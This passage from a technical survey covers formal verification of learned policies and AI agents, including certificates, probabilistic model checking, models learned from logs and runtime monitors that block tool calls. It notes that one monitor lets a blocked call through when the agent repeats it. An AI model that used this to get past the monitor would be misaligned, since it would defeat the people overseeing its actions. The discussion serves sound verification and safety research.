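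The inequality is safe to use but can reject a valid barrier. In the corridor, x − 9 proves that the rule holds, but no λ satisfies the inequality at every position. A step from 0 m to 1 m gives −8 ≤ −9λ, so λ must be at most 8/9. The inequality must also hold at 9.5 m, which the robot never reaches but where it would stay under the model. This gives 0.5 ≤ 0.5λ, so λ must be at least 1. Oumer and colleagues point out that a failed search for a certificate doesn't refute the property.

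Using several functions together can help. Suppose two robots swap loads at every step, so that loads (a, b) become (b, a). Both loads start between 0 and 1, and a must never exceed 1. The set "a at most 1" isn't an invariant, because b might exceed 1 before a swap, and no other single linear inequality proves the rule either. The set "a at most 1 and b at most 1" is an invariant, even though neither inequality gives one alone. Oumer and colleagues call such a list of functions a vector certificate.

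A control barrier function shows that at every state in the set, some available action keeps the robot inside it. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, contrasts such certificates with those for a fixed controller. A control barrier function doesn't show that the trained policy will choose a safe action, just as EF dock doesn't show that the robot will dock. An engineer can fix this by adding a filter that replaces any action that would take the robot out of the set. The proof then covers the policy together with the filter.

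### Ranking functions

An invariant can't prove that the robot reaches its goal, because a robot that stands still in a safe place also stays inside the invariant. For F(goal), the verifier needs a ranking function R on the states of an invariant I, and a fixed number ε above 0, such that:

- R(s) is positive at every state s in I outside the goal.
- From every such state, each step lowers R by at least ε.

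Here I needs to meet only the start and step conditions. Suppose some execution from an initial state s₀ never reached the goal. All its states would be in I and outside the goal, so after n steps the rank would be at most R(s₀) − nε. For large enough n this is zero or negative, which contradicts the first condition. So every execution satisfies F(goal) and reaches the goal within R(s₀)/ε steps, rounded up.

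In the corridor, the goal is to be at or beyond 8 m. The rank R(x) = 8 − x is the remaining distance. It is positive before the goal, and every step lowers it by at least ε = 0.5. It starts at 8, so the robot reaches the goal within 16 steps. The 2 m grid failed because it did not record progress within a cell. The rank falls at every step, so the proof does not need cells.

The fixed ε matters. A robot that covers half of the remaining distance at each step lowers its remaining distance forever and never arrives.

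A ranking function can also provide a proof where no finite merged model does. For the robot that doubles its distance d from a wall until it is at least 1 m away, the function R(d) = −log₂ d is positive whenever d is below 1, and each doubling lowers it by exactly 1, so it proves that the robot gets at least 1 m from the wall wherever it starts.

For a rule such as G F dock, the rank may rise again after each visit. The rule holds if the rank is always nonnegative and falls by at least ε at every step that starts outside the dock, because the robot then can't stay outside forever.

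### Certificates for general LTL rules

For an arbitrary LTL rule, the verifier again takes the product of the closed loop with a Büchi automaton for the negated rule, and must show that no run visits marked states infinitely often. A rank assigns a non-negative integer to each state of this product. It proves that the rule holds if no transition increases the rank and every transition from a marked state decreases it by at least 1. A rank that starts at 20 can decrease at most 20 times, so the run visits marked states at most 20 times.

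For the robot that waits at its dock, may make one trip and then retires, the rule is F G dock and only the trip state is marked. The waiting and trip states have rank 1, and the retired state has rank 0. The robot can wait forever without changing the rank, and the only transition out of the trip state lowers it from 1 to 0, which proves the rule.

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to circuit designs, with a small neural network as the rank. Its worked example is a buffer that repeatedly fills from 0 to 7 packets and empties again. The buffer must be full infinitely often and empty infinitely often. To find a violation, the automaton guesses a moment after which the buffer will never again be full, or never again be empty.

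Before the guess, the rank is 14. If the automaton guesses "never full again", the rank becomes one more than the number of steps until the buffer is next full. This is at most 14 and falls by 1 at each step. When the rank reaches 1, the buffer is full, which contradicts the guess, so the automaton has no transition there and the rank never jumps back to 14 in the product. The rank for "never empty again" works the same way.

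### Certificates on pairs of states

A closure certificate is a function T on pairs of states, designed so that T(x, y) is at least 0 whenever the system can get from x to y in one or more steps. Murali and colleagues ensure this with two conditions that apply whenever the system can go from x to x′ in one step. First, T(x, x′) must be at least 0. Second, for any state y, if T(x′, y) is at least 0, then T(x, y) must be too. By induction, these conditions cover paths of any length. To prove safety, the verifier shows that T(x, y) is negative whenever x is an initial state and y is an unsafe state, and that no initial state is unsafe.

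Their example has initial states 1, 3 and 5, unsafe states 2 and 4, and a system that moves from every state to 0. A polynomial barrier would have to change sign repeatedly between 1 and 5, which requires at least three zeros, so it cannot be quadratic. The linear function T(x, y) = −y works because it is nonnegative only for y = 0, the only state the system ever moves to.

Pairs also let a termination proof combine several ranks. A system can run forever even if every step lowers at least one of its two ranks. For example, it can alternate between ranks (1, 0) and (0, 1). But a system must stop if, for every two states it visits, however many steps apart, at least one of finitely many ranks is lower in the later state. The alternating system fails this stronger test because both ranks return to their original values after two steps.

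Murali and colleagues prove that an execution visits a region only finitely often by requiring T, measured from the initial state, to fall by a fixed amount from one visit to the next. Since T has an upper bound and must stay nonnegative, the visits must end. Applying the same argument to the product of the system and an automaton proves rules written in LTL.

The drawback is that a system with n variables needs a function of 2n variables. The case studies of Murali and colleagues have only one or two dimensions. The search for this function took about 10 minutes for a one-dimensional oscillator, 1 hour and 50 minutes for a two-dimensional one, and about 1 hour and 30 minutes for a rule that two heated rooms eventually stay warm.

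For the one-dimensional oscillator, they found the linear certificate T(x, y) = 10 − 4.094y and report that a linear program found no linear barrier. But B(x) = 4.094x − 10 is a linear barrier. It is negative at all initial states and positive at all unsafe ones, and every step of the system as printed ends below 2.2, where B is negative. The linear program probably replaced the "if … then" condition with an inequality, which rejects valid barriers, as in the corridor example. This case study therefore does not show an advantage of using pairs, although the example with states 1 to 5 does.

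Later work extends the idea. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) uses such functions to construct controllers, and *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) includes a three-dimensional case in which the system must eventually stay out of a region.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

For a simple robot, an engineer can guess the certificate. For larger systems, researchers increasingly train a neural network to propose one and have a solver check it. Abate describes this as a loop between a learner and a verifier:

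1. The learner fits a candidate to sampled states and transitions.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state or transition where the candidate violates a condition.
3. If the verifier proves that there is none, the certificate is valid. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the samples and tries again.

Suppose the learner's data contain only 1 m steps by the corridor robot. The learner proposes R(x) = 8 − x as a rank that falls by at least 1 on every step. The solver returns the step from 0 m to 0.5 m, where the rank falls by only 0.5. The learner adds this step to its data and proposes R(x) = 16 − 2x, which passes the check.

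*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that a learned certificate carries no guarantee by itself, because the network only approximates the function it should represent. A candidate that meets the required condition at a million samples may still fail between two of them. One way to rule this out is to bound how fast the functions in the condition can change, so that if the condition holds at each sample by a large enough margin, it also holds between samples. Other verifiers use MILP, an SMT solver (which searches for numbers that satisfy a logical formula), or the same bound propagation used for policies. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) instead uses a finite number of trajectories and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

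Giacobbe and colleagues train their rank on random transitions of the product. For a transition from state s to state s′, the training error is

ReLU(V(s′) − V(s) + ε),

where V is the network's output and ε is included only if s is marked. The error is zero exactly when the rank behaves as required on that transition. They then round the network's weights to whole-number arithmetic and give the rounded network to an SMT solver, so that the solver checks the same function that serves as the proof.

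With two hidden layers of 8 and 5 units, this method solved 180 of 194 tasks based on ten circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The best commercial tool solved 156, and the academic model checkers nuXmv and ABC solved 117 and 57. But on one design, training never reached zero error and the method solved none of ten tasks, while the commercial tool solved all ten. On another, the older tools took less than a second and the new method took a few minutes. The tasks are also all circuits with finitely many states and contain no learned policies, so only the proof is learned.

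A language model can replace the network as the learner. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate a certificate written as an explicit formula, along with a controller if the system needs one. SMT solvers check the certificate's conditions. Conditions that the solvers can't settle or encode go to Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. A language-model agent writes the Lean proof and repairs it when Lean reports an error.

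In one example, a system with two coordinates must stay out of a disc of unsafe states. The model's proposed invariant is the unit disc around the origin, which leaves proving that the motion points inwards everywhere on the unit disc's edge. The formula for the motion contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds, but Lean accepted the third attempt at a proof.

Cao and colleagues verified 81 of 105 systems this way. A single proposal without feedback would have been enough for 63. When they ran each checker alone on the 81 successful certificates, the SMT solvers confirmed 59 and Lean confirmed 64. The solvers confirmed all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean confirmed 34 of those 40, but took more than ten minutes on average.

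Cao and colleagues also checked whether proofs from five earlier pipelines met the exact conditions. Of the 51 systems that at least one of these pipelines could handle, the pipelines verified 19 by their own standards, but only 11 of those proofs met the exact conditions. Some pipelines had left out a small region around the resting point, and some had accepted a solver's answer that allows a small numerical error. Cao and colleagues verified 40 of the 51. Their four tasks are stability, convergence from a given region, invariance and safety, so the results don't cover general LTL rules. The controllers are also explicit formulas rather than deep networks.

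### Whether the burden of proof has only moved

Marzari and colleagues object that methods that use learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Abate agrees that the burden shifts, in his case to finding the certificate. The objection is right, but the new task differs from the old one in important ways.

A certificate check covers one step regardless of how long executions are, so the verifier no longer has to follow them. But it must check that step from every state in the invariant, which is usually a much larger region than the set of initial states.

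Nobody has to trust the learner, either. If poor training data or a language model's mistake produces an invalid candidate, the solver rejects it. This can waste a lot of time but can't make the proof unsound.

Reasoning about the networks is still hard. To check the step condition, the solver must account for every action the policy can take at states in the invariant, and if the certificate is also a network, the solver must reason about both networks at once. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, notes that the computation needed for SMT and MILP checks typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the certificate. Even with the tiny networks that Giacobbe and colleagues used, checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks.

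A failed check is also less informative than a violating run. The solver's counterexample may start from a state that no execution reaches, as with the robot at 9.5 m, so it shows that the certificate is invalid, but not that the policy is unsafe. Better learning cannot fully remove this uncertainty, because the problem is undecidable without a time limit.

Like any proof based on a model, a certificate covers only the steps the model allows, so the real robot may pass 9 m if it can move more than 1 m per step.

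For policies with memory, an invariant can exclude impossible combinations of position and memory that a box includes. If the robot only drives forwards, for example, the invariant can require that its memory records a visit to the crossing only when the robot is at or beyond the crossing. The induction works as before, on pairs of position and hidden state. But finding an invariant becomes much harder, because a recurrent layer of 32 units adds 32 variables. Only 25 of the 105 systems in the benchmark of Cao and colleagues have five or more.

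## Random environments and models estimated from data

The guarantees so far cover every step the model allows, however unlikely, and many robots cannot meet them. If a wheel slips badly once in a million steps, some execution ends in a collision, so AG(not collision) is false. The verifier then rejects this robot just as it rejects one that crashes often. Distinguishing the two requires the probability of each outcome, and the guarantee changes from "on every execution" to "with probability at least p".

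### Markov decision processes and PCTL

A Markov chain is a transition system in which each arrow has a probability, and the probabilities of the arrows leaving a state add up to 1. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers one or more choices, which have no probabilities themselves, and each choice is a probability distribution over next states. Usually the agent makes the choices. Here the agent is fixed, so the choices represent the part of the environment whose likelihoods nobody knows. For example, whether a person stands in the aisle is a choice, and in either case a wheel slips with probability 0.01. An adversary is a rule for making these choices. Once we fix an adversary, every LTL formula has a definite probability at each state.

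Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces A and E with a probability. The formula P≥p[ψ] is true at a state if ψ holds with probability at least p, whatever the adversary does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* presents PCTL as the natural choice for agents built on language models, whose outputs are random.

As in CTL, every temporal operator needs its own quantifier, which causes the same loss as before. Suppose the traffic controller at the depot flips a fair coin to pick the aisle. Then "P≥0.9[G not north] or P≥0.9[G not south]" is false, because "G not north" and "G not south" each hold with probability 0.5, but the rule itself, "G not north or G not south", holds with probability 1.

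Running a monitor beside the robot fixes this too, but the monitor must now be deterministic. Suppose a robot scans pallets 1 and 2, and after a bell it scans one of them again at random. The rule forbids repeats, so every run breaks it. A monitor that guesses beforehand which pallet will be scanned again is right half the time, so the highest probability of reaching "bad" in the product is 0.5, although the real probability of a violation is 1. Guessing was harmless when the verifier only checked whether some path reaches "bad", but it makes a probability bound unsound.

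### Every execution and probability one

Suppose a robot keeps trying to grip a pallet until it succeeds, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1/2. In one possible execution every attempt fails, so AF gripped is false. But the probability that the first n attempts all fail is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the robot grips the pallet with probability one and P≥1[F gripped] is true. In the usual terms, the robot satisfies F gripped almost surely but not surely.

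When each state has finitely many successors, a safety property that holds with probability one also holds on every execution. An execution that violates the property has a bad prefix, and the probability of that prefix is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is above zero. Allowing exceptions of probability zero therefore helps only with liveness.

In a finite Markov chain, the verifier can decide whether the robot docks with probability one without knowing the exact probabilities, by checking whether a path to the dock remains from every state the robot can reach before docking. If there are N such states and each has a path, then each has one of at most N steps, which the robot follows with probability at least some common q > 0. The chance of missing the dock for kN steps is then at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows.

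The robot at the gate satisfied AG EF dock but not AF dock. If the gate opens with a fixed positive probability at each step, the robot docks almost surely. This guarantee fails if an adversary controls the gate, because the adversary can keep it shut forever. It can also fail if there are infinitely many states. Suppose the gripper wears out, so that the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on. Success is always possible, but the probability that every attempt fails is 1/2.

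### How risk builds up over a run

Suppose a verifier proves that, from every safe state, the next state is safe with probability at least 0.99. At least 99% of the runs that are safe so far then remain safe at each step, so an agent that starts in a safe state stays safe for n steps with probability at least 0.99ⁿ. This bound is about 0.37 for 100 steps and about 0.00004 for 1,000 steps, and it is exact if the risk is exactly 1% at every step. To guarantee 0.99 over 100 steps from per-step bounds alone, the verifier must prove that the risk per step is at most about one in ten thousand.

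Probabilistic guarantees differ most from universal ones in how they extend to long runs. An inductive invariant covers runs of any length because every step preserves it with certainty. If each step is guaranteed safe only with a probability below 1, these probabilities multiply, so the guarantee for the whole run weakens with every step.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) studies another way steps can combine, in which a tool-using agent takes actions that are safe individually but unsafe together. For example, an agent may read a confidential file and later email a stranger. If each action has zero risk on its own, multiplying per-step risks will not detect the problem. The violation is a bad prefix, so the model must include a monitor that records whether the agent has read the file.

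### What a probability says about one execution

Each run still either satisfies the rule or violates it. A probability of 0.99 means that runs that satisfy the rule make up at least 99% of all runs, weighted by likelihood. Over 10,000 independent runs from the same state, the user should expect at most 100 violations, but can't tell from the probability which runs will violate the rule.

The guarantee may also stop being true during a run. Suppose a robot has a 0.02 probability of meeting a wet floor, collides half the time on wet floors, and never collides on dry ones. At the start the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so P≥0.99[G not collision] is true. Once the robot has driven onto a wet floor, the risk is 0.5 and the formula is false. AG(not collision), however, remains true at every later state if it is true at the start. The soundness proof for ACTL needed this property. An engineer who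 needs the probability to stay high throughout the run has to check a stronger formula, such as AG P≥0.99[G not collision], and even that allows runs that collide, by the argument about bad prefixes.

### Supermartingale certificates

The risk may rise or fall along a run, but on average it stays the same. In the wet-floor example, the average risk after the first step is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.01, the same as before it. A supermartingale certificate uses this fact to bound the risk over any number of steps. It is a function V on states that meets three conditions:

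- V(s) ≥ 0 at every state s.
- V(s) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state s.
- From every safe state s, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(s), whichever choice the environment makes.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s₀ is then at most V(s₀). To prove this, stop each run at its first unsafe state, and let Vₙ be the value of V after n steps, or at the stopping point if that came earlier. By the third condition, the expected value of Vₙ never rises, so it is at most V(s₀). If a run has reached an unsafe state within n steps, Vₙ is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. Hence

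probability of an unsafe state within n steps ≤ expected value of Vₙ ≤ V(s₀).

The right side doesn't depend on n, so the bound also holds without a time limit.

Suppose a robot is d metres from the edge of a long platform. Each step takes it 1 m away from the edge with probability 2/3 and 1 m towards it with probability 1/3. The function V(d) = 1/2ᵈ is 1 at the edge, and its expected value after one step is

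(2/3)(1/2ᵈ⁺¹) + (1/3)(1/2ᵈ⁻¹) = 1/2ᵈ.

The robot therefore has a probability of at most 1/1,024 of ever falling off if it starts 10 m from the edge. Per-step bounds cannot show this. At 1 m from the edge, the next step is fatal with probability 1/3, so the best per-step guarantee that covers every state is a 2/3 probability of staying on. Over ten steps, this guarantees a probability of less than 2%. The certificate gives a stronger bound because it accounts for how rarely the robot gets that close to the edge.

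If no function meets the third condition, the verifier can allow the expected value of V to rise by at most c per step. The same proof then bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps by V(s₀) + cn. If V is 0 at safe states and 1 at unsafe ones, and c = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and is useless from then on.

When V(s₀) = 0, the certificate proves safety with probability one. But V is then also 0 at every successor, because it is never negative and its average over the successors is 0. The states where V is 0 therefore form an ordinary inductive invariant, and the condition on averages proves nothing extra. Claims of probability-one safety from average conditions are therefore suspect. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan whose title states that such guarantees "do not hold" for one type of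 stochastic barrier function.

For liveness, a ranking function only has to fall on average. Suppose R is never negative and its expected value falls by at least ε > 0 per step until the robot reaches the goal. Then the robot reaches the goal with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most R(s₀)/ε. For the robot that retries its grip and succeeds half the time, let R be 2 before success and 0 after it. Each attempt lowers the expected value of R from 2 to 1, so the expected number of attempts is at most 2. No ordinary ranking function, which must fall at every step, exists here, because a failed attempt leaves the robot in the same state.

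Researchers also train neural networks as supermartingale certificates, but good results on training samples again don't guarantee anything about the states between them. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this by building bounds on the network into the training objective. It studies systems that evolve in continuous time with continuous noise, where the supermartingale condition involves second derivatives of V. ReLU networks are unsuitable as certificates for these systems because their output has kinks.

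### Bounding the risk of a neural policy

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents an early method for bounding the probability that a neural policy fails within k steps. The policy is a network without memory, the environment is deterministic and known, and the randomness comes from faults. In the experiments, the controller has a 0.2 probability of carrying out each action twice in one step.

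It groups states into boxes and divides each box into parts in which the network always picks the same action. Each part becomes one choice of an MDP, and the probabilities come from the faults. The system's location within a box is unknown, so treating the parts as choices lets the verifier assume the worst one without assigning a likelihood to each. A box counts as failed if any state in it has failed.

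Bacci and Parker prove by induction on k that the probability of failure within k steps from a state s is at most the highest such probability from its box in the MDP. The state s lies in one of the parts, and the matching choice gives every fault its true probability. Each real successor lies in the corresponding successor box, so the bound for k − 1 steps applies to it. The bound for k steps follows because the highest probability over all choices is at least the probability for this choice.

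They applied the method to a pendulum and to a pole balanced on a cart, using policies with three hidden layers of 64 units and runs of up to seven steps. The pendulum's MDP grew from about 160,000 states to about 225,000 over 50 refinements, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cart's MDP had about 75,000 states, and its analysis took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero. No combination of these faults makes the pendulum fail within seven steps from there, even though at least one action sticks in 79% of seven-step runs.

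*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes the time limit and extends policy predicate abstraction to systems with both probabilities and environment choices. A policy is safe for a threshold p if no combination of adversary and starting state leads to an unsafe state with probability above p. As before, if the merged model is safe, the policy is safe too.

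Counterexamples become more complicated because a single path is seldom likely enough to exceed the threshold p, so the verifier has to collect several paths whose probabilities add up to more than p. Even if each path is possible in the real system, there may be no single starting state from which all of them are possible. Suppose p is 0.3 and the merged model has two unsafe paths from the same starting cell, each with probability 0.2. If one is possible only from the left half of the cell and the other only from the right half, the risk from any real starting state is 0.2, but the risk in the merged model is 0.4. The verifier removes this false alarm by splitting the starting cell.

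Vinzent and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates with a correct answer, because their state variables are integers in a bounded range. In practice, it can run out of time. They narrowed the worst-case risk to an interval for 32 combinations of task and policy, using limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The table shows some results for policies that were trained without regard to the cost of moves and could pick any action.

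| Task | Units per hidden layer | Worst-case probability of an unsafe state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 h |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 h |
| 8 blocks | 16 | 0.95 to 1 | 8 min |
| Transport | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | stopped at the limit |

The algorithm finished on 16 of the 32 cases and narrowed the interval for the probability of failure to less than 0.3 on five more. On ten of the remaining 11, the interval was still 0.1 to 1, so the policy could still always fail. General probabilistic model checkers solved only one of the 32, but they had to treat the network as an ordinary automaton, and some could represent its numbers only approximately.

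The policies did badly. The lowest upper bound on risk for any policy is 0.19, and ten of the 16 completed analyses found a worst-case risk of 0.95 or more. An engineer can learn a good deal from these probabilities about which policy to improve, whereas a check of AG(not unsafe) would have rejected every policy.

### When the model comes from logs

All these bounds assume that the transitions and their probabilities are known. Nobody knows them for an agent that browses websites or edits code, so engineers estimate them from logs. They count how often each state follows another, then analyse the resulting model with a model checker.

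A model estimated by counting logged steps can lack transitions that occur in real executions, which makes it unsound. If a step never occurred in the logs, its estimated probability is zero, and the verifier then proves that it cannot happen. Suppose a tool call succeeded in all 1,000 logged attempts. The data show only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the true rate is 0.3%, about 26% of runs with 100 such calls contain a failure, but the model gives a probability of zero.

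Merging states causes a second error, because a frequency averaged over past runs may not fit the present one. Suppose that in 5% of logged runs an agent deletes the old data once the tests pass, always because the user has asked for it. If the state doesn't record the request, the model assigns every user a 5% risk of deletion. The real figure is near 100% for users who asked and near 0% for the rest. Bacci and Parker avoid this error by treating differences between states in the same box as choices and assuming the worst one.

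*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds such models for tool-using agents automatically. The program records the agent's variables at every tool call. It then learns a decision tree of yes-or-no conditions, such as "the agent has written at least one file", chosen because they help predict the next tool. Each leaf of the tree is a merged state. The MDP's choices are the tools, and each outcome's probability is its share of the logged outcomes for that state and tool. The model includes only transitions that appear in the logs.

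A model checker then computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both figures assume the most favourable choices, although Koohestani and colleagues call them conservative risk indicators. If one available tool always works and another always fails, the lowest probability of failure is 0, even if the agent always picks the tool that fails. A high minimum probability of failure is a serious warning, but a low one does not show that the agent is safe, so a safety guarantee needs the maximum instead.

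The program also scores each run by its likelihood under the model and raises an alarm when the score is unusually low. Leaving out unseen transitions suits this purpose, because an unseen step should raise an alarm. Koohestani and colleagues tested the detector on a simple agent that reads and writes files, with 1,000 baseline runs of randomised file operations and 1,000 runs with injected faults. The detector found runs of abnormal length and runs with an abnormal balance of reads and writes, but it raised many false alarms for the second kind. They report no detection rates.

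The plan is to reduce the false alarms with counterexample-guided splitting, which the prototype doesn't yet include. This method would treat a violating path as spurious if the logs don't support its steps. In the original method, a spurious path was one that the system could not produce. A path that nobody has recorded may still be possible, so refinement may discard a real danger.

Koohestani and colleagues guarantee that if the model satisfies a property, then all logged runs satisfy it. They acknowledge that the model may miss anything the logs don't contain. An engineer could verify the logged runs by checking them directly. The model adds predictions about new combinations of logged steps, but the experiment did not test how accurate those predictions are.

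*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) handles missing transitions by smoothing. It learns a Markov chain from logs and adds a small constant to the count of every transition that a domain expert considers possible. If one of these transitions never occurs in the logs, its probability comes from the constant and not from evidence. For example, if the constant is 1 and five transitions are possible from a state with 184 recorded steps, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/189, or about 0.5%.

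One approach starts from the property AG(not unsafe). While the agent runs, a program computes the probability of G(not unsafe) from the current state and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. In driving simulations, the program gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that produced no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept about 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed than with prompting. These improvements were measured only in the tested scenarios, and they are useful even if the probabilities are only roughly right.

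### What samples can guarantee

A statistical guarantee is usually "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples, the estimate is within ε of the true value. For rules with a time limit, an engineer can obtain such a guarantee without a model of states. If 300 independent runs of 100 steps contain no violation, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such runs violate the rule. Each sample is a whole execution, so the result doesn't depend on merging states or multiplying per-step probabilities. The runs must come from the conditions in which the agent will work.

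Rules without a time limit need more information, because finite runs cannot show what happens later. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives PAC guarantees for eventually reaching a state, provided the engineer knows a lower bound on the probability of every transition that exists. The bound limits the chance of missing a transition. If every transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance that 1,000 visits to a state miss a given one is at most about 0.00004. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) covers all of LTL on Markov chains, given the same kind of bound. The bound is hard to justify for an agent built on a language model, because the model samples each word from a distribution that gives almost every continuation some probability, and the smallest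 probability may be far too small for the bound to be useful.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of the learned model. A robot crosses a building with a known map, but the rooms contain moving adversaries whose behaviour is unknown. A neural network learns to map each state of a room to one of finitely many learned states, while the robot learns a policy on them. A planner then picks a policy for each room. Unlike methods that train a policy together with a supermartingale, this one needs only a simulator, not known transition probabilities.

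The guarantee concerns a discounted value, in which reaching the goal after i steps counts as γⁱ, for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, success after 100 steps counts as 0.37. Let L be the average distance between the model's predicted distribution over next states and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, averaged over the states the robot visits, the real and predicted values differ by at most

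γL / (1 − γ).

The guarantees depend on two main assumptions: every run eventually resets, and the learned states preserve the labels for goals and dangers. Another theorem extends the guarantee from single rooms to the whole building if training in each room covers the states the robot will later meet there.

The estimate of L comes from simulating the robot, recording the probability that the model assigned to each next state that occurred, and subtracting the average from 1. About 15,000 transitions are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, whatever the size of the state space. But this estimate can be much too high. If a fair coin decides between two next states and the model correctly assigns each a probability of 0.5, L is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

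The reported bounds on L range from 0.32 to 0.78. At γ = 0.99, even a bound of 0.32 allows the values to differ by up to 32. Because all values lie between 0 and 1, the bound on L would have to be below about 0.01 to constrain the difference. The theorem is valid, but it guarantees nothing about the policies' values in these experiments, so the evidence for the model's accuracy comes from the comparison with simulation.

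| Environment | Share of runs that reach the goal | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, 8 adversaries | 0.89 | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 20 adversaries | 0.39 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life point | 0.55 | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 life points | 0.70 | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 life points | 0.57 | 0.346 | 0.008 |

The predictions are good for the video game Doom. For the grid worlds, the prediction with three life points is 43 times too high. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations because they lie between the success rate and the observed value, but they should be compared with the observed value, since that is what the model predicts.

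### Checking language-model agents run by run

If no trustworthy model of the agent exists, engineers can still check each execution as it happens. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, says that verifying whole systems that contain a large language model is currently impractical, and recommends such runtime checks as a complement. These checks establish a trace-level fact only about the current run. The survey also notes that ordinary temporal logic cannot express a limit on the rate of false alarms within a run, because this requires counting.

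Many rules for tool-using agents refer to data. For example, a rule in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) requires that approval for an object come before any irreversible action on it. A monitor with a fixed list of labels cannot express this rule if new objects keep appearing, so the paper uses a first-order temporal logic, which can quantify over objects. It applies the monitors to recorded runs from two existing security benchmarks.

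*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also checks rules before each tool call. If the proposed call would complete a bad prefix, the program can block it. A rule such as G(search implies F cite), which requires every search to be followed by a citation, has no bad prefix, so the program can evaluate it only when the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez compared two ways of responding to violations, using seven language models and twelve types of task. In the first, the program blocks a call that violates a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. In the second, the program ends the run after three violations of the same rule. This gave the worst results for four of the seven models, because the agents had no chance to recover. The first method was more successful, but it doesn't guarantee that any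 given execution will follow the rule, since an agent can still break it by repeating the call. Elkoussy and Perez report that agents rarely did so, which is a statement about frequency.
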